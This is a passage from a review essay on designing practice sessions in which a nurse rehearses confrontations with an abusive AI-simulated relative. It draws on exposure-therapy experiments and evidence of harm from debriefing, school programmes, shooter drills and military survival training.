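The same reassurance could weaken the practice, because it may act as a safety signal and it gives users a reason to ignore whatever surprises them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, interview researchers sometimes did not follow up unexpected details because they knew a model had produced them. Similarly, a nurse who fails to answer a simulated mother's remark might decide that a real mother would never say it, and so learn nothing from the failure.

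How much this matters depends on the purpose of the practice. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) found that medical learners judged a simulated patient's realism less by how natural the dialogue sounded than by whether it matched what they were practising. To rehearse her wording, the nurse needs a character who responds sensibly to what she says, and she can do that knowing it is an AI. Exposure also requires her to feel some of the fear she feels at work, and knowing the character is an AI is more likely to interfere with that.

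An experiment could test whether telling people that an AI wrote hostile messages makes practice less distressing, and whether it also makes practice less effective. Researchers would send all participants the same hostile messages, tell half that an AI wrote them and the other half that a person did, and record their distress. A week later, every participant would face an angry actor. If the AI group was less distressed in practice but coped just as well with the actor, the AI label would have made practice safer without making it less effective. If that group was less distressed in practice but coped worse with the actor, the label would have made practice safer but less effective.

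## Experiments on dose, framing and the freedom to stop

A trial of a whole programme can show that it works without showing how harsh the opponent should be, what users should know beforehand or whether they should be able to leave. Answering those questions requires experiments that change one feature at a time. Most such experiments have studied fear of crowded buses, small rooms, spiders or audiences. Using their results to design practice with a hostile AI means assuming that fear of an angry person works in much the same way.

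### How intense practice should be

An AI opponent could keep up the pressure by turning harsher whenever the user calmed down. *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment* (Richter, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule in 124 German patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. All of them had twelve sessions of CBT, including bus rides and visits to the places they feared most. The researchers told about half of the patients, chosen at random, to raise their own fear whenever it fell by two points on a ten-point scale during these exercises. These patients did so by bringing on unpleasant symptoms, for instance by breathing too fast, or by naming the disaster they expected.

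In the places patients feared most, the instructions raised fear during the first ten minutes to 4.2 out of 10, compared with 2.7 in the other group. They made no significant difference on the bus. At the end of treatment, the patients who had raised their fear had improved less on two of the four main outcomes, by 0.46 and 0.36 standard deviations. Four months later, the groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. Richter and colleagues did not correct for testing four outcomes, but both early differences would remain significant after a simple correction. The extra fear therefore probably slowed improvement for a while, and there is no sign that it helped later.

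This result counts against the advice to make exposure as frightening as possible, but it counts less against the theory that people learn from surprise. Breathing too fast made patients more afraid, but it did not make them think they were more likely to faint or die, so they were no more surprised when nothing happened. Patients who still expected a disaster before their last bus ride had improved less than others, but their fear was closely tied to this expectation, and the analysis could not separate the two. Like fast breathing, louder screaming from a simulated mother may raise the nurse's heart rate without testing any new prediction.

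In an earlier experiment that Blakey and Abramowitz describe, Deacon and colleagues (2013) worked with 120 people who were afraid of the bodily sensations of anxiety. One group breathed too fast for three one-minute rounds, with slow breathing and a long rest after each. Another group kept going without rests until they thought the harm they feared was only 5% likely. The group that kept going improved more. A week later, 10% of them tolerated fear less well than they had after treatment, compared with two-thirds of the group that rested. The difference may not be due to intensity alone, because the group without rests may also have practised for longer, and its members stopped when their prediction had changed, however frightened they were. Both experiments fit the idea that intensity helps only as far as it tests what a person expects.

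Hartanto, Kampmann and colleagues (2014), in *Controlling Social Stress in Virtual Reality Environments*, varied the opponent's hostility directly. Twenty-four students each had two 16-minute job interviews with a virtual interviewer. The program drew on 95 friendly exchanges ("Why do you want to work for our company?") and 95 critical ones ("Are you sure you want to work for our company?"), and changed the mix every four minutes. Both interviews began and ended with an even mix, but one became entirely friendly in between and the other entirely critical.

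| Share of critical exchanges | Distress (0–10) | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Time the student spoke (seconds out of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 82.3 | 178 |
| A quarter | 3.7 | 84.5 | 120 |
| Half, at the start | 3.6 | 85.8 | 102 |
| Three-quarters | 4.4 | 90.2 | 71 |
| All | 5.4 | 92.6 | 51 |
| Half, after the friendly stretch | 3.9 | 82.6 | 134 |
| Half, after the critical stretch | 4.3 | 92.5 | 83 |

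A designer can evidently raise stress by changing what a character says, but lowering it again is harder. When the interviewer became milder after the critical stretch, students reported less distress, but their hearts beat as fast as before. Their heart rates were ten beats per minute lower when the same even mix followed a friendly stretch. If the nurse reports that she feels better after a tirade, her body may still be stressed, so software that relies on her ratings could increase the pressure too soon.

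Students also spoke for less than a third as long to the critical interviewer as to the friendly one. If people practising with a simulated mother react the same way, a harsher mother will give them less practice at what they came to learn. Students with more social anxiety were more distressed than the others when every exchange was critical, but no more distressed when none was. Hartanto and colleagues measured stress but did not test whether anyone became better at interviews.

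One way to deal with such differences is to let users set the level. Premkumar, Heym and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Self-Guided Virtual-Reality Exposure Therapy for Public-Speaking Anxiety*, invited 32 students who were afraid of public speaking to give a 20-minute talk to a virtual class in each of two weekly sessions. Every five minutes, the students reported their anxiety in a pause menu and could change settings such as the audience's size and reactions. They chose harder settings as they went on, while their anxiety and heart rates fell, and they were still less afraid of public speaking a month later. The study had no comparison group, so the students may have improved simply by giving two talks. The researchers had also encouraged them to make the task harder. Still, the study suggests that people who control the difficulty won't necessarily keep it low.

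### How many sessions, and how far apart

More sessions usually mean more practice, so it is hard to tell whether the number of sessions matters in itself. In *Desensitizing Anxiety Through Imperceptible Change*, Banakou, Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave two groups the same material over different numbers of sessions. People with a moderate fear of public speaking wore a headset and talked to a virtual counsellor. Copies of the counsellor stepped out from behind him, slowly turned into other people and sat down, until the participant was facing an audience. Sixteen people did this in one session, and 14 did it in five sessions over about three weeks, with a larger audience each time. Another 15 only chatted with a virtual person about everyday subjects.

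A week after their last session, everyone introduced a rock concert to a large virtual audience. On most measures of anxiety, one session did at least as well as five, and both did better than the chat. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an advantage of five sessions. The audience also grew more smoothly in the single session, which may have made up for the lack of repetition. Banakou and colleagues call it a feasibility study and want a randomised trial to follow. The final test was also in virtual reality, so it can't show whether either group became calmer in front of real people.

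Bados López, in *Revision de algunas creencias en el tratamiento cognitivo-conductual de la agorafobia*, reviews several older comparisons. Côté and colleagues treated people with panic disorder in either 17 sessions with a therapist or seven sessions and eight phone calls of about 11 minutes. The two groups did equally well for up to a year. Al-Kubaisy and colleagues had patients with various phobias practise alone for 90 minutes a day. All of them saw a therapist six times to review their progress, and in one group the therapist also accompanied them on six of the exposures. This made no difference to most patients, but those with social phobia did better on some measures when accompanied. That exception matters for practice with an AI because social phobia is the closest of these fears to a fear of angry people.

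Daily practice has no clear advantage over weekly practice. In 1980, Foa and colleagues found that ten daily sessions worked better than ten weekly ones, but they studied only 11 people, all of whom went through both schedules, and did not follow them up. Chambless (1990) compared the same schedules in 36 people with agoraphobia or specific phobias. The two groups improved equally, still did not differ six months later, and had similar dropout rates. Some people declined to take part because they could not accept daily sessions, mostly due to their working hours but sometimes out of fear. Neither study tested anything like a user replaying the same argument six times in one evening.

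Yuksel and colleagues (1984) tested two rules for when patients with phobias should move on to something harder. In their study of 28 patients, one group moved up when their anxiety had fallen by two points on a scale from 0 to 8, and the other waited for a fall of four points. Both groups had improved equally six months later, but the faster group needed six hours of exposure instead of eight. Bados López notes that the researchers relied on ratings by patients and therapists without observing behaviour, and that a fall from 7 to 5 may not mean the same as a fall from 5 to 3. The result still suggests that the nurse doesn't need to be calm before she faces a slightly angrier mother.

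### What to tell people beforehand and afterwards

Stress reappraisal teaches people that a pounding heart can help them perform. It draws on a theory of challenge and threat, in which people weigh the demands of a situation against their resources for meeting them. In this theory, people experience a challenge when their resources seem greater, and their bodies respond in a way that helps performance, but they experience a threat and perform worse when the demands seem greater. Reappraisal aims to make a challenge response more likely by having people count their arousal as a resource. The nurse would tell herself that her heart is sending more oxygen to her brain and muscles, so that she can think and speak.

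*Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) pooled 44 results from 35 randomised studies with 5,638 participants. Some studies taught people to reinterpret their arousal during a particular task, while others taught them that stress is generally beneficial.

| Results included | Number | Effect on performance (d) |
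|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0.23 |
| Reinterpreting arousal | 33 | 0.22 |
| General message that stress is beneficial | 6 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Either message with other content, such as imagery | 5 | 0.45 |
| Written tasks | 30 | 0.20 |
| Tasks in front of or with other people | 14 | 0.34 |
| All, after adding 11 results that were probably missing | 55 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.23 means that the average person who received the message did better than about 59% of those who did not. The last row, which lowers that figure to about 56%, is probably a fairer estimate, since small studies with disappointing results seem to have gone unpublished. The larger effect of the combined programmes comes from only five results, and the added content may itself have helped. Bosshard and Gomez found that benefits tended to be larger in tasks involving other people, such as speeches and salary negotiations,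 than in written tasks. That would be good news for the nurse, but the difference was not quite significant.

The message takes almost no effort to deliver, so even a small benefit could justify it. However, the participants were about 23 years old on average, and none of the studies investigated a clinical population. In one of them, telling disadvantaged students that stress is beneficial did not improve their grades. If a nurse on an understaffed ward is right that the demands on her exceed her resources, thinking differently about her heartbeat won't help much. The message is also hard to reconcile with the breathing exercises of stress inoculation, which are meant to slow a racing heart. Blakey and Abramowitz cite an experiment in which such exercises did not make exposure more effective.

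People's beliefs about why they succeeded may matter more than their beliefs about stress. Powers and colleagues (2008; also described by Blakey and Abramowitz) gave vitamin C tablets to some students who were afraid of enclosed spaces. They told one group that the tablet was a sedative that would make the exercise easier, another that it was a stimulant that would make it harder, and a third that it would have no effect. All three groups then did 30 minutes of exposure. A week later, fear had returned only in the group that believed it had taken a sedative. These students had less confidence in their ability to cope, which seemed to explain the difference.

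A nurse who does well with a simulated mother could likewise credit an easy setting or the fact that the mother was only a program. The app shouldn't hide either fact, but its review could point to what the nurse did herself, such as finishing her sentence while the mother was shouting. It would help if the mother did not calm down automatically, because then the nurse would have something to take credit for.

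Safety information can also have unintended effects. Gangemi and colleagues (2012) asked anxious patients and healthy people to read short stories and judge how dangerous each situation was. Only the patients saw more danger when the person in the story took precautions. A page of warnings and crisis numbers might therefore lead an anxious user to think a rude chatbot is dangerous. In another experiment, an ethics board required researchers to remind claustrophobic students that they could stop at any time, and Blakey and Abramowitz think the reminders may have changed how safe the students felt. Users still need to know they can stop, since consent depends on it, but one calm explanation before the start is probably better than repeated alerts.

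The overall effect of a briefing or a review is harder to determine. In the trial by Richter and colleagues, therapists in both groups discussed every exercise with patients before and after it, so the comparison cannot show whether these discussions helped. The trials with language-model characters provide better evidence for one part of a review, because feedback on people's replies improved their skills or kept them from declining. Reviewing a rehearsal in this way is quite different from psychological debriefing after a real trauma.

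### Leaving and coming back

Exposure therapists used to follow what Bados López calls a golden rule, that a patient must stay in the feared situation until anxiety falls substantially. In 1986, Rachman and colleagues tested this rule in 14 people with agoraphobia. Half stayed until their anxiety had dropped to at most half its peak. The others left as calmly as they could when it reached about 70 out of 100, waited until it fell to 25, and went back. After eight sessions, the two groups had improved equally in avoidance, confidence, depression and fear during a test, and they kept these gains for three months. An earlier study of 18 patients by de Silva and Rachman (1984) also found equal improvement in two such groups, and both did better than patients on a waiting list.

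Of the seven patients who were free to leave, three never did, and the other four left only 13 times in 128 exercises. As a group, the seven felt less afraid and more in control than the patients who had to stay, perhaps because they knew they could go. Those who left reported less fear and less desire to leave on their next attempt, and they improved about as much as the patients who stayed.

These findings suggest that letting the nurse take a break would not ruin her practice, but the evidence is thin. The 1986 study had only seven people in each group and would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 1.6 standard deviations, so following the golden rule could still work somewhat better.

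An exit that prevents the feared event, however, can keep people expecting it. Lovibond and colleagues (2009) taught 65 volunteers that certain images came before an electric shock, and that pressing a button would cancel it. They then showed one of the images several times without shocks. Volunteers who had the button during this stage still expected more shocks from that image afterwards than those who didn't, as the theory of safety signals predicts. For the nurse, the equivalent would be a button that, just before the dreaded insult, makes the mother apologise instead.

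Taking such a button away also has a drawback, though it may be temporary. In an experiment in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people strongly expected shocks again when they suddenly lost an easy way to avoid them. The expectation faded when no shocks came. Precautions against something harmless can even create fear. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 213 people and found that about a quarter of those who took such precautions came to expect more harm, compared with almost nobody in the control group.

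The timing of a precaution may explain some of the conflict. Goetz and Lee (2015) had 67 people repeatedly touch something contaminated. One group held a tissue, another cleaned their hands after each touch, and a third did neither. In a later test, the people who had cleaned their hands went further than the other two groups. The tissue kept people from fully facing what they feared, whereas those who cleaned their hands had already faced it. Similarly, the nurse could hear the insult and answer it before pausing to recover. The researchers did not select people who feared contamination, so this explanation is tentative.

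An exit may matter even if nobody uses it. Sy and colleagues (2011) found that students who feared enclosed spaces benefited less from exposure when safety aids, such as a window they could open, were available, whether or not they used them. Powers and colleagues (2004) also found that available aids reduced the benefit. These results conflict with the two agoraphobia studies, in which patients knew all along that they could leave, possibly because those patients had instructions to return, so leaving was part of the exercise.

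Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008), in *Safety behaviour*, argued from such evidence that therapists should stop rejecting every precaution. They proposed "judicious use", letting patients rely on precautions to a limited extent, mainly early in treatment, partly because people who feel safer may attempt things they would otherwise refuse. The later meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues (2016) supported neither side. Blakey and Abramowitz, reviewing much the same literature, concluded that precautions tend to interfere with treatment and that therapists should phase them out as soon as patients are willing. But they noted that most experiments allowed precautions throughout or not at all, and so did not test the early, limited use that Rachman and colleagues proposed.

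Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019) then ran such a test in *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors*. They gave 60 adults with a serious fear of spiders four sessions of exposure over two weeks, either with limited precautions or with none. Both groups improved greatly and kept their gains for a month. The groups did not differ significantly in their results or in how acceptable or tolerable they found the treatment. The trial could have missed a difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations, so it doesn't prove that precautions are harmless. The similar acceptability ratings also count against Rachman's side, whose main reason for allowing precautions was to make treatment easier to accept.

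None of these experiments tested what happens when someone quits for good. Bados López takes it as established that avoiding a feared situation for a long time is harmful, but a nurse who deletes an app has only given up an exercise. She may be no worse off unless the last session also made her avoid patients' angry relatives, so it is worth asking her later whether it did.

### A session plan for the nurse

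The plan in the table assumes that an educator at the hospital sets up the exercise and can be reached while the nurse practises. "Tested" means researchers compared the feature with an alternative, though not in exercises with an abusive AI. "Inferred" means the feature follows from a theory, or from studies that used it without varying it. "Guessed" means someone has to choose a rule with little evidence to guide the choice.

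| Element | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The educator asks about recent assaults, trauma symptoms, psychosis, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol dependence, serious heart disease and current treatment. Anyone who reports one of these talks to a clinician before practising. | Inferred |
| Briefing | The nurse learns what the mother may say, how to stop her and why a racing heart can be useful. | Tested for the message about arousal, with a small benefit; otherwise guessed |
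| Prediction | She writes down what she fears will happen, how likely it is and how distressed she will be. | Inferred |
| Starting level | The mother is curt and critical but does not insult or threaten. The nurse expects a distress of 4 or 5 out of 10. | Guessed |
| Rating of distress | The program pauses every five minutes and asks for a number from 0 to 10. | Inferred |
| Rule for moving up | The mother becomes one step harsher when distress has fallen by two or three points and the nurse agrees. | Tested in phobias |
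| Pause | The nurse presses a button at about 7, rests until she is down to 2 or 3 and goes back. | Tested in agoraphobia |
| Stop word | Typing "stop" or pressing a second button ends the session for good, with no attempt to persuade her to stay. | Inferred |
| Automatic stop | The program pauses at a rating of 8 or after a minute's silence. It ends the session and alerts the educator if she mentions harming herself. | Guessed |
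| Review | She compares her prediction with what happened and gets feedback on two or three replies. | Tested for feedback; otherwise inferred |
| Spacing | She practises once or twice a week, for about 20 minutes. | Tested for daily against weekly sessions; the length is guessed |
| Later check | After a week and again after a month, a colleague plays a different relative, and the educator asks about sleep and avoidance. | Inferred |

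Most of the screening questions come from the trial by Richter and colleagues, which excluded people with psychosis, suicidal intent, substance dependence, certain serious illnesses or other ongoing treatment. Its results therefore can't show whether exposure would harm these people. The question about assaults is an addition for nurses. It should not be used to exclude everyone who has experienced violence at work, since they may have the most to gain.

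The starting level is well below the 8 out of 10 at which the mother begins in the ChatGPT exercise, although that scale measures her anger and this one measures the nurse's distress. Hartanto and colleagues mention treatment manuals that aim for a distress of 5 to 7, as a rule of thumb. Starting near the bottom of that range gives the nurse room to move up. Her forecast of her own distress will be imperfect. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* notes that people with panic disorder tend to expect more fear than they go on to feel. If the nurse predicts a 7 and reports a 4, she learns even before the review that the exercise distressed her less than she expected.

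The educator would use a fall in the nurse's distress to decide when to make the mother harsher, but shouldn't use it to judge whether the nurse has learned to cope. For that, the educator would look at whether the nurse's prediction came true and how well she answered. The mother could move from criticism to accusations, then shouting, then insults. Threats of violence would come last, if at all, and only with the educator in the room. On the ward, the right response to a threat may be to leave and call security, so the exercise should count that as a success.

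The pause and the stop word need separate buttons. After a pause, the nurse returns to the same conversation, with the mother's insult not taken back, so she can find out that she is able to continue. If the mother apologized when they resumed, it would spoil this. The stop word has to work instantly and outside the language model, which might ignore it.

The automatic stop is the least certain part of the plan. If the threshold is too low, the program would interrupt people who were coping, and they might conclude that a rating of 8 is dangerous, but a high threshold would miss people who type calmly while they are panicking. Silence is also ambiguous, because the nurse may be thinking or a colleague may have walked in. The program would therefore usually pause and ask before ending the session. Heart rates stayed high after Hartanto's interviewer eased off, so the nurse should also have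 ten quiet minutes before she returns to work, although that number is another guess.

Immediate results can mislead in both directions. The students who believed they had taken a sedative looked fine until their fear returned a week later. The panic patients who had raised their own fear were behind at the end of treatment but had caught up after four months. Blakey and Abramowitz therefore recommend following people for at least four weeks. If the nurse handles her colleague's angry father well but has begun swapping shifts to avoid the entrance, the educator should stop the practice and help her see a clinician.

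## Evidence of harm and who is most at risk

The nurse's session plan has screening questions and stopping rules because practice might hurt someone. Nobody has measured how often practice with an abusive AI harms people. The closest evidence comes from debriefing after trauma, mental health lessons, school shooter drills and mock interrogation of soldiers, which all stirred up distress, or drew attention to it, to protect people. Many of these programmes achieved little, and some left people worse off.

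### Debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, people go back over a frightening event soon afterwards, usually in a single session, and hear that their reactions are normal. It spread widely before there was good evidence for it. The Cochrane review *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) covers 15 randomised trials with people whose trauma was at most a month old. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and the reviewers could pool data from only nine. In the table, a positive number means debriefed people had worse PTSD symptoms than the control group.

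| Follow-up | Difference in symptoms (standard deviations) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 months | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6–13 months | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

Debriefing did not help at any point, and the middle row suggests slight harm. In one trial, debriefed people had 2.51 times the odds of PTSD a year later, with a plausible range of 1.24 to 5.09. At those odds, if 10% of people develop PTSD without debriefing, about 22% would develop it with debriefing. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

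Harm from debriefing may take time to appear. According to *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find negative effects. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed people injured in road accidents for three years. Among those with severe early symptoms, the people who had been debriefed tended to stay ill, while the others tended to recover. But long follow-up does not always reveal harm. In *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006) wrote to more than 1,000 women four to six years after a trial that had found possible harm at six months. Among the 534 who replied, the debriefed women were neither better nor worse off. For trauma at work, *Revisiting the debriefing debate* found four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with significant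 harm, but no consistent benefit overall. There is therefore stronger evidence that debriefing fails to prevent PTSD than that it causes PTSD.

Nobody knows why it sometimes does damage. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that going over the trauma again may interrupt the recovery most people make unaided. *Recovery after Minor Traffic Injuries* mentions another possibility, that treating people who would have been fine anyway makes some of them feel unwell.

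A rehearsal with a simulated mother also stirs up distress in people who may not need help. But the mother is invented, the nurse meets her several times, and the purpose is to prepare for the next encounter, not relive the last one. The difference is smaller if a hospital assigns the exercise to a nurse a week after a real father has hit her. More sessions might not solve the problem, since Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019) could not recommend several sessions for everyone exposed to trauma either, in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*. It would be safer to ask the nurse how she is, leave her to recover if she is recovering, and offer treatment if she is not.

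### Mental health lessons for whole schools

The MYRIAD trial tested mindfulness lessons in 85 UK schools with 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14. Researchers randomly assigned schools either to continue their usual social and emotional teaching or to include ten mindfulness lessons taught by their own teachers. The main results, published in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022), showed no advantage for pupils' mental health after a year.

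Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the lessons had small negative effects at one year, which had disappeared by the second. In the larger of two groups of schools, pupils who had taken the lessons scored one point higher on a well-being scale that runs from 14 to 70, but only about 42% of pupils in that group completed the second follow-up, mainly because of the pandemic. Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) found in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* that pupils at higher risk of mental health problems engaged less with the lessons and responded less well to them.

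WISE Teens, an Australian programme, had clearer ill effects. It taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment developed for people who harm themselves. Harvey and colleagues (2023) compared eight weeks of the programme with ordinary lessons in more than 1,000 young teenagers. Afterwards, the WISE Teens group reported more depression and anxiety than the others, and worse relationships with their parents. Most of the differences faded over the following months, but the group still reported worse relationships with their parents.

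Small studies of similar teaching had been encouraging. *Preventing Emotional Dysregulation* describes a pilot with 72 Irish schoolgirls in which a 22-week course greatly reduced emotional symptoms. That course was much longer, which may explain the different result, but a successful pilot doesn't guarantee that a programme will be harmless when a whole year group takes it.

Other programmes have shown similar harm. *Debate: Where to next for universal school-based mental health interventions?* reports that Guzman Holst and colleagues found at least one negative outcome in a third of the high-quality studies of group programmes in schools. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because studies that measure many outcomes can find a bad one by chance. About half of the negative outcomes were in particular groups, such as younger pupils, poorer pupils and those with existing mental health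 problems.

One explanation is that the lessons teach vulnerable pupils to notice their distress without giving them enough help to manage it. Jones and colleagues call the evidence for this weak. If the explanation is right, asking the nurse to rate her distress every five minutes could harm her by repeatedly drawing her attention to how bad she feels.

The disagreement about school mental health programmes is partly about what young people would get without them. Foulkes and Stringaris (2023), in *Do no harm*, argue that some programmes increase distress and that researchers need to find out for whom. Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023) reply that most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries, so withholding school programmes also does harm. *School-Based Prevention Targeting Non-Suicidal Self-injury* describes a trial with 11,110 adolescents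 in which a course called Youth Aware of Mental Health reduced suicidal thoughts and attempts, while training school staff and screening pupils did not. The course was five sessions of role-play, so acting out difficult situations is not harmful in itself.

If an employer required every nurse to practise with a hostile AI, many users would not have asked for help and nobody would have assessed them individually. The same was true of the school programmes, but the comparison is otherwise loose. The school lessons were gentle and taught to children, whereas the simulated mother is designed to upset adults. The school trials can show that even mild programmes sometimes backfire, but not how much hostility is harmful.

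### School shooter drills

About 95% of US public schools hold drills to prepare for a gunman, according to the National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025). Some drills consist of locking the door and sitting quietly in the dark. Others have included actors, blank gunfire and fake blood.

The National Academies found only about two dozen studies of how pupils and staff react to drills, and just one had a control group. In that study, Zhe and Nickerson (2007) randomly assigned 74 pupils, aged roughly 9 to 12, either to half an hour of training and a calm drill or to a control group. The drill did not make the pupils measurably more anxious, but with so few pupils, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 0.66 standard deviations or more.

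Ten other studies, mostly surveys, compared pupils or staff before and after drills. Pupils generally felt better prepared afterwards but often less safe. Across all the studies, between 10% and 65% of pupils reacted badly. The range is wide because the drills differed and researchers asked about them in different ways.

One of these surveys covered about 10,000 pupils in New York State. After two drills, pupils were less afraid of harm at school and thought a shooting less likely, yet they reported staying home and missing classes more often because of fear. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individual pupils, and those who answered before and after the drills may have differed. But the result suggests the nurse could also feel calmer and still avoid the unit's entrance.

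The most alarming figures come from social media. ElSherief and colleagues (2021) examined more than 27 million posts linked to 114 schools, from the 90 days before and after a drill. Words associated with depression became 39% more common after the drills, and words associated with stress and anxiety became 42% more common. The increase lasted the full 90 days. However, members of an anti-gun-violence group had identified the schools, and the posts could have come from parents or activists instead of pupils. Several mass shootings also occurred during the period.

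Adults may overlook a child's distress. In a survey of 108 young people at a hospital emergency department, about a third said drills had made them more anxious or depressed. Their caregivers consistently rated these symptoms as milder. Only one teacher in ten reported that their school offered mental health support after a drill.

The National Academies want states to ban realistic simulations and deception in school drills. No study has compared realistic drills with plain ones, so this advice is based on professional consensus, reports of distress and general research on learning. It is still reasonable, because there is no evidence that simulated gunfire helps children learn lockdown steps such as locking a door.

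Like practice with a hostile AI, the drills simulate a danger that could arise in the same building. But pupils usually cannot refuse, and many were unsure whether the gunman was real. The nurse chooses when to begin and knows that the mother is software. A hospital could easily remove this protection, for instance by sending staff unannounced abusive messages to see how they respond.

### Mock interrogation of soldiers

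Military survival training is the closest of these programmes to practice with a hostile AI, because skilled role-players frighten and pressure people who have already learned how to respond, but it is far more severe. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* describes a US course in which trainees' heart rates peaked at an average of nearly 174 beats per minute during a mock interrogation. Their cortisol levels were five times as high as in the classroom week.

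In *The effects of captivity survival training on mood, dissociation, PTSD symptoms*, Suurd Ralph, Vartanian and colleagues (2017) studied a four-day Canadian course with two interrogations, one much harsher than the other. During the course, soldiers' moods worsened and their symptoms of PTSD and dissociation (a sense of detachment from one's body or surroundings) increased. Almost every measure was worst around the harsher interrogation, but all recovered once the course ended.

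The soldiers' recovery shows that healthy people can go through extreme simulated hostility without obvious lasting damage. Suurd Ralph and colleagues describe temporary stress as necessary for stress inoculation, but they did not test whether the soldiers would cope better with real captivity, so the study doesn't show that the training works.

Strong reactions were not always a bad sign. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* includes a study of 44 US soldiers in which those whose cortisol rose most tended to perform better under interrogation. *Spontaneous and Deliberate Dissociative States in Military Personnel* (Taylor and Morgan, 2014) reports that 13% of trainees dissociated on purpose and that 76% of those found it helpful.

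Dissociation before any stress is more worrying. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2008) questioned 774 soldiers at the start of a selection course for the US Special Forces, and those who reported any dissociation were less likely to pass. Having once feared for one's life may matter too. Among 57 soldiers at a US Army survival school, ordinary infantry soldiers with that history had the sharpest rise in dissociation, while Special Forces soldiers with it had the smallest, perhaps because the army had already rejected candidates who react badly to stress.

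These soldiers had passed medical checks and trained under supervision, so their recovery is weak evidence of how someone with PTSD would fare practising alone. But they were also hungry, short of sleep and unable to leave, which put them under much more strain than a nurse who can close her laptop after 20 minutes.

### Which people need more care

No study has compared how different groups react to a hostile AI. Evidence from other treatments supports some of the usual warnings, while others are sensible precautions.

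**PTSD and dissociation.** Exposure therapy makes some traumatised patients worse, but usually only briefly. Foa and colleagues (2002) tracked 76 women with PTSD after an assault as they began to retell the memory in therapy. PTSD symptoms clearly worsened in 10.5% of them, anxiety in 21.1% and depression in 9.2%. The women who got worse benefited as much from the treatment in the end as the others, and were no more likely to drop out. This is good evidence against refusing to help people because they have a traumatic past.

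It is weaker evidence that they would be safe with an abusive chatbot, because their therapists helped them through a memory and did not insult them. The particular worry about dissociation is that software can't detect it. A user who has gone blank may stop typing, or keep typing short, polite answers that look like composure. A school counsellor told researchers about a pupil who relived an earlier trauma during lockdown drills. A text program may miss a reaction like this that a teacher in the room can notice.

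Trauma treatment reduced PTSD more than waiting did, without increasing serious adverse events, in a trial of 155 patients who had both PTSD and a psychotic disorder (van den Berg et al., 2015), although many clinicians had feared it would make psychosis worse. Patients received either prolonged exposure or a therapy that combines recalling the trauma with eye movements. Later analyses found that treated patients were also less likely to become victims again. But these patients had trained therapists, and some patients in the Danish Challenge trial went into hospital when their voices got worse, even though a therapist was present during treatment. Nobody has tested unsupervised hostile AI in people with psychosis, so until someone does, people with psychosis should practise only with a clinician who knows them.

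**Depression and suicidal thoughts.** The evidence is mostly indirect. Role-play reduced suicide attempts in the large school trial, but the main analysis excluded the pupils for whom the question matters most, those who had already attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts. Hostile practice could plausibly harm people who are severely depressed. If a simulated mother calls the nurse useless, a confident nurse may disagree, but a severely depressed one may take it as confirmation of what she already thinks. The session plan's rule that anyone with suicidal thoughts talks to a clinician first is a precaution, since no trial has measured the risk.

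**Children and teenagers.** The school programmes provide some direct evidence of harm in this age group, although most effects were small and temporary. But girls who had already experienced dating violence seemed to benefit from practising with a virtual man while a facilitator was in the room. Autistic children may need different preparation. Staff who taught autistic children aged four to eight told researchers that drills overwhelmed the children with sudden changes and crowded, dark rooms. A typed conversation doesn't involve such rooms, but a character's abrupt change from friendly to cruel might cause similar confusion. Incidents involving ordinary chatbots are another reason for an adult to supervise.

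**People living with an abuser** could be injured even if the practice itself goes well. Someone who rehearses standing up to a violent partner in the app may try the same lines at home, and the partner may respond with violence. Campbell and colleagues (2003) studied women killed by their partners in 11 US cities and found that the risk of being killed was higher for women who had left a partner after living together. Leaving is different from arguing back, but both challenge an abuser's control.

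The Canadian resistance programme reduced rape, which counts against the idea that teaching women to resist generally puts them in more danger. But it focused on acquaintances and new partners. No trial seems to have tested rehearsed confrontation among people who live with their abuser. An AI could instead help them practise telling a friend, phoning a helpline or explaining the situation to a doctor. Even that is risky if the abuser checks their phone, so an app should not keep a transcript unless the user asks for one.

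Excluding everyone in these groups would be a mistake. A rule against admitting anyone who had recently suffered violence would turn away about a third of the nurses in the American union's survey. It would also give people a reason to lie on the screening form, and the program would treat those who lied as low-risk. A better system would offer supervised practice to people who report a problem, and refer them to treatment if they need that more.

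### Why small studies cannot establish safety

Suppose that practice seriously harms a proportion p of users, and that n people take part in a study. The chance that none of them comes to serious harm is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Researchers usually treat a value of p as implausible if it would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The rule of three comes from setting the probability of a clean result to 0.05 and solving for p, which gives approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

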